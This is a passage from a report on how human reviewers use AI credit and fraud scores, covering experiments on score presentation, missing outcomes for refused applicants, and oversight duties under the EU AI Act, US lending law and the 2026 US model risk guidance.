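The message works by grouping cases she would get wrong with cases she would get right, but it has to use the right cutoff. The group "above 30%" averages 65%, so she refuses them all, including the safest. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that a good cutoff is generally close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone should switch from refusing to approving. That point would be about 83% instead of 50% for a lender that loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

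The specialists in this experiment had no useful information beyond the score. Their best strategy was to approve everyone above 50% and refuse everyone else, so the yes-or-no message gave them all the information they needed. Yet the published figures imply that they fell about 6 percentage points short of the best possible result, because they kept departing from the message. Specialists who believed they had insight that the AI lacked responded less to it.

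A reviewer who has extra information may need the exact score. Suppose she learns by phone that an applicant has just lost a job, which lowers the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points. She should now refuse an applicant who started at 60% and approve one who started at 80%, but she can't tell which is which if she sees only "above 50%". A lender should therefore find out whether its reviewers have useful extra information before it simplifies the score.

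### Applicants who never got a loan

When a reviewer refuses an applicant whom the score favours, the lender never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, so there is no outcome to check the decision against. If a default costs the lender five times what a good loan earns, the refusal saves money only when the chance of default is more than one in six. The four studies handle these missing outcomes differently.

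| Study | Treatment of refused applicants | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Mostly measure changes in the size of credit limits; in one check, count a missing transaction as a refusal | How refused customers would have paid, and whether they had asked for credit at all |
| Chen and colleagues | Leave them out, because the company may not keep their data | Whether the AI and the officer were right when both refused |
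| *The Power of Disagreement* | Counts wrongful refusals, according to Lu | How reliable that count is, unless the company lent to these applicants anyway |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Use past loans with known repayment, so every refusal in the experiment has an outcome | How people would have repaid whom the original lender turned away |

Refused customers leave no payment record. Changing the size of a credit limit largely avoids this problem, because a customer with a smaller limit still leaves one. Costello and colleagues found slightly larger effects when they counted missing transactions as refusals, so ignoring refusals probably did not create their result.

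In Chen and colleagues' data, officers made 61% of the loans against an AI recommendation to refuse. These loans show how people the AI would have turned away actually repaid. The researchers assumed that the company would otherwise have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate, and they compared the loans with that rather than with making no loan. They also rely on the company's statement that officers rarely refuse anyone the AI approves. If that is true, nearly every disagreement between officer and AI resulted in a loan that the researchers could examine.

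Because applications are assigned to officers at random, a lender can learn about refusals without lending to everyone. Suppose one officer approves 80 of 100 applicants, of whom 4 default, and a more lenient colleague approves 90 of 100, of whom 7 default. The two groups of applicants should be alike, so the ten extra approvals led to three extra defaults. That 30% default rate is well above one in six, so the stricter officer was right to refuse such people. A real comparison would need thousands of applications, two officers who rank applicants in much the same order, and the number of refusals by each officer, which a lender could record without keeping personal data.

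### Facts that the model lacks

The suppliers did better on firms with little public data, and the Chinese officers did better when an interview turned up something new. The specialists in the coarsening experiment had nothing to add and did best with a signal that left them little room to depart from the AI. Liu describes the same contrast in earlier research, which finds that people are weak at processing information but good at discovering it. Reviewers should therefore spend their time looking for information that was unavailable to the model, rather than reanalyzing the data it already has.

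To add information the model lacks, loan officers have to know what it has already used, and with 20,000 variables they can't guess. Suppose the AI lowers its estimate of an applicant's chance of repayment from 85% to 70% because of a lawsuit. An officer who hears about the lawsuit in the interview might take off another 15 points, counting it twice. If a feature attribution lists the lawsuit among the reasons for the score, she can avoid that mistake. She can also ask the applicant about it, and if she learns that the parties will settle next month, she has good reason to raise the estimate.

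## What laws and supervisors ask of the person who reviews a score

The main rules on scoring in the EU and the United States mostly place duties on the firms that build or use a scoring system, and those duties depend on what the system scores and for what purpose. The rules don't specify that a loan officer must be able to see whether a score already accounts for a lawsuit, though seeing this would make her less likely to count the lawsuit twice.

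### Which scores the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act imposes heavy duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals, as opposed to companies, and establishing their credit scores. These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat credit scoring as high-risk because a score often determines whether someone can get a loan, a home or a telephone contract, so a biased or mistaken system can do serious harm. The score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a system that only marks applicants "good" or "bad" is also high-risk.

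The purpose of the credit also matters under the draft, which classes mortgages, ordinary loans and credit card limits as essential services, but not premium credit cards, travel loans or margin trading. A system that only sets prices is outside the category even if it uses a credit score, but one that scores and prices applicants in a single process is included.

According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a credit agency's system is high-risk even if the agency passes its scores to a lender that makes the decision. An analyst at that lender may therefore receive a score from a regulated system but not the data behind it. But a system that only monitors existing loans for the lender's internal risk management is not high-risk, so the Act's oversight duties don't cover an analyst who reviews its warnings.

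An explicit exception covers fraud detection systems, meaning those whose main purpose is to find suspicious patterns, such as forged identity cards or altered income statements, rather than to judge whether someone can and will repay. Under the draft, the exception applies even if a lender later uses the result in its credit assessment. A lender could then reject a loan application because of a false fraud alert that wasn't subject to the oversight duties for credit scores.

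| What the system scores | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person's risk of default on a loan application | Yes | It assesses creditworthiness |
| A possibly forged income statement | No | Its main purpose is to detect fraud |
| An online card payment | No | It doesn't assess the buyer's creditworthiness |
| A suspected money mule | Usually no | Other EU law covers money laundering |
| A company's credit or sustainability | No | The company is not a natural person |

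The third row applies the rule to the merchant's payments, and the last row applies it to scores like Robeco's. The EU regulates providers of ESG ratings separately. The fourth row changes if the system also assesses creditworthiness. The last row might change if a lender scores the owner of a small company as an individual because she guarantees its loan.

Some software for high-risk uses is exempt because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task. In one of the draft's examples, a chatbot that gives a public benefits case handler facts about an applicant, such as her age, is exempt if the handler reviews those facts and doesn't rely solely on the chatbot. In another, a chatbot that answers legal questions about an applicant's eligibility for benefits is high-risk because its answers influence the decision. By analogy, a tool that only retrieves passages from a loan file might be exempt,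 but one that scores the applicant and attaches passages to the score would not be.

Another exemption covers software that improves the result of a completed human activity, which might include a score that evaluators consult only after they decide. But the exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, and predicting default from someone's payment history and income would probably count as profiling.

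### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight, which is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a firm has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, the firm that develops the system, must either build oversight measures into it or identify measures for the firm that uses it to carry out.

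The European Commission's *Article 14* contains the text as amended to July 2026. The left column below paraphrases what the system must let its overseers do. The right column suggests evidence, not listed in the Act, that would help a loan evaluator do it.

| What overseers must be able to do | Evidence that would help a loan evaluator |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Error rates for different kinds of applicants and inside the review band |
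| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | The share of wrong scores that evaluators have accepted |
| Interpret its output correctly | How well predicted risks match actual default rates, and what any feature attribution compares the applicant with |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Documents that confirm or contradict the inputs, and facts that the model lacks |
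| Intervene or stop the system | Signs that the same error affects many applicants, and a procedure for stopping |

These requirements concern what overseers are able to do, and a lender could formally meet several of them without improving any decisions. A short training course might teach evaluators about overreliance without helping them spot wrong scores. Telling an evaluator that she accepted 17 of the last 20 scores that turned out to be wrong (invented figures) would show her the problem much more clearly.

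Article 14 also does not require a particular kind of explanation. It mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what can help overseers interpret a score. A lender could use SHAP, similar past cases or a readable model. It could even use a method that does not improve decisions, as was the case with feature attributions in the fraud experiments.

However, the first paragraph of the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a supervisor could reasonably ask a lender to show that its reviewers do. Records of who clicked "approve" would show only that someone was present. The lender could best answer by comparing how many wrong scores reviewers corrected, and how many right ones they overturned, with and without seeing the evidence.

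Article 14 does not require a person to approve every credit score. It requires at least two people to separately confirm remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but has no similar rule for lending. A lender might therefore comply by having a few people monitor the whole system, provided they can disregard its output in any particular case. They would mainly need figures on groups of applicants, while an evaluator who decides single applications also needs evidence about each applicant.

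### Reasons for the applicant and evidence for the analyst

According to Wilson, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives applicants the right to a meaningful and understandable explanation of an automated credit decision. In SCHUFA (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on when a score is itself the decision, and in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), it ruled on explaining the procedure actually applied. The EU's consumer credit directive adds a right to human intervention, which applies from 20 November 2026.

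Any lender whose evaluators almost always follow the score faces the practical question of whether the score is itself the decision. An evaluator who has one minute, no extra information and no real power to disagree adds little to the decision. To show that its evaluators really decide, a lender would need records of what they examined and when they departed from the score.

An explanation of the procedure actually applied has to be faithful to it. A passage that is only related to the score can help an analyst notice a mistake, but it would mislead an applicant who took it as the reason she was refused.

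In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, govern the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains that when a lender owes an applicant a statement of reasons, it must identify the specific principal reasons, whatever technology it used. These rules also cover business credit, although the notice procedures differ for some companies. A company's credit score can therefore lead to a duty to give reasons in the United States, even though the same score is not classified as high-risk in the EU.

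The principal reasons can be hard to identify. For the invented applicant with high credit use and a recent late payment, the order of the splits in the tree determined which of the two signs had the larger contribution in TreeInterpreter, even though her score stayed the same. A letter that put the largest contribution first would therefore start with a different reason depending on the tree. The lender could list both reasons here, but with 23 inputs and room for only a few reasons, the choice of method could determine whether a reason appears at all.

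An applicant needs to know why the lender refused her so that she can correct a mistake or improve her chances next time. Even a perfect list of reasons would not be enough for the evaluator, who needs to know whether refusing her is right.

| | Reasons for the applicant | Evidence for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| When it is useful | After a refusal | Before the decision, including for approvals |
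| What it should reflect | The actual grounds for the refusal | Anything that bears on whether she will repay |
| Example | "Recent late payment" | A bank statement showing that the late payment belongs to someone else |
| Similar past cases | Of little use as a reason, and a risk to other people's privacy | Useful if they include actual outcomes |

A lender that uses one list for both purposes will probably serve the evaluator badly. The list leaves out facts that the model never received, and if the firm prepares it only for refusals, evaluators get no help spotting bad loans that the model would approve.

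An evaluator who overrides a score has to record her reasons in enough detail for the lender to pass them on to the applicant. Suppose an applicant's score is high enough for approval, but the evaluator refuses the applicant, whose employer has just closed. The closure is then the principal reason for the refusal, but software that writes the refusal letter from the model's attributions would give unrelated reasons.

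According to Legal 500, a Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will give people rights to notice, explanation, correction and human review when automated technology contributes to important decisions such as lending. The rights have limits, and a lender that sends a qualifying federal credit notice can avoid sending a second one under state law. A reviewer needs to see what the applicant disputes as well as the original score. If an applicant says a late payment isn't hers, the reviewer can't settle the dispute with the payment's SHAP value, which shows only how much the payment affected the score.

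### American guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors look at the same scores, but they are concerned with the losses a bank may suffer if it relies on a bad model, whether the model scores people, companies or payments. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced their main guidance on this subject, which dated from 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

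The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A bank's credit and fraud classifiers qualify. A scorecard probably does too, because its points come from statistical analysis, even though an evaluator can add them up by hand. Fixed rules that aren't based on such theory don't qualify. If a bank scored companies with a table of revenue thresholds like Robeco's, the guidance probably wouldn't cover the table, but it would cover a classifier trained to imitate the table's scores.

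The guidance's best-known idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. Reviewing one application is a different job. An evaluator who overrides a score changes the result for only one applicant, and the model will make the same mistake about the next one unless someone reports the problem. The guidance encourages such reports by treating user feedback as a way to improve models.

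It also describes how people who use a model's output can guard against errors that remain after testing. They can learn the model's limitations, monitor its performance and supplement its output with other information. A warning about these limitations helps a reviewer decide a case only if it is specific. For example, a fraud analyst could see how often the model is right inside the review band, and a loan evaluator could see which facts the model lacks.

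Under the guidance, banks should compare a model's outputs with what later happened. A bank could easily extend this comparison to its reviewers by recording the original score, the evidence shown on screen, the final decision and the outcome. Legal 500 advises lenders to ask whether people can override a tool and whether anyone tracks those overrides. Without these records, a bank might know that its model is right 90% of the time but not whether its reviewers make the final decisions more or less accurate.

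Models from outside suppliers are harder to check. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a supplier may withhold a model's code, data or method, but still considers understanding the model's design and performance part of sound practice. A bank that wants its evaluators to see similar past cases, or reasons that accurately reflect how the model produced a score, should negotiate for them before it buys the model.

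### When the score and its explanation fall under different rules

The American guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with limited supervision. The agencies call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI model.

The guidance can therefore cover only part of some explanation systems. OCBC's system for finding money mules, for example, scores customers with a classifier but explains the scores with a language model. If an American bank used the same design, the guidance would cover the classifier but not the language model, even though analysts mostly read the written explanation. The bank could test the score thoroughly and still give its analysts an explanation that exaggerates how much one factor contributed to it.

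Banks must still control such tools despite the exclusion. The Federal Reserve leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management, and Legal 500 warns that other rules on sound banking, privacy, information security and outside suppliers may still apply. The agencies also plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they issue more specific guidance, a sensible bank would check each written explanation against the attributions and records it is supposed to summarise.

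A tool can also become part of the decision without anyone planning it. Legal 500 describes a bank that buys software to organise companies' financial statements. The software starts to flag possible breaches of loan conditions, then drafts parts of the credit memo, and eventually the bank's risk ratings change with its output. Nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the tool for this use. An analyst who reads its draft may not realise she is reviewing a model's assessment.

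The same article recommends that the credit file show what the AI reviewed, what it ignored or assumed, and where people used their own judgement. A memo that only repeats the tool's summary doesn't show all of this. A useful note might read, "The model lowered the rating because of a lawsuit; I have seen the signed settlement and raised it one step." Another analyst could check that note, and the bank could later find out whether such changes tend to be right.

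Evidence also creates responsibilities once it reaches the reviewer. A dated warning about a borrower may later help to show that the bank knew of a problem and did nothing. But sending analysts every possible warning could lead them to overlook serious ones if false alarms arrive faster than they can review them.

### Whether human review is a safeguard

Many of these rules assume that a person can catch a model's errors. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubted this. They suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a similar complaint that too many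 people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Wilson, writing for the CFA Institute, considers human judgement and oversight indispensable even when automated tools improve decisions, but warns that people often accept an AI system's output and explanations uncritically. Wilson therefore discusses evaluative AI, which presents evidence for and against several possible conclusions instead of recommending one. For a loan, the evaluator might see six years in the same job as evidence for approval and a recent late payment as evidence against it, and would then weigh the two. This could reduce overreliance because there is no recommendation to accept, but the evaluator would also lose an accurate score. A lender would have to test whether the benefit outweighs that loss.

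A firm can be accountable for its results and still have people review individual cases, but the two positions conflict when it has to decide what its experts should work on. The experiments don't resolve this conflict, since explanations helped some loan evaluators but not the fraud analysts.

Some errors are almost impossible to notice when reviewing one case at a time. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of self-employed borrowers will default, but the true figure is 8%. A reviewer who handles 50 of these loans should expect four defaults, while the model predicts two. Even if the model were right, she would see four or more about 14% of the time, so four defaults give her little reason to suspect an error. A lender with 5,000 such loans should expect 400 defaults rather than the predicted 200, and could hardly miss the difference. For errors of this kind, a manager responsible for the overall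 results is a better safeguard than many individual reviews.

Accountability for results works less well for applicants the lender wrongly refuses. They receive no loan, so they never appear in the default figures, and a manager could meet every target while turning away good borrowers. Human review at the applicant's request is valuable here because applicants know facts about themselves that are missing from the model's data, and they have a strong incentive to prove them. The reviewer needs time to check that proof and the authority to change the decision.
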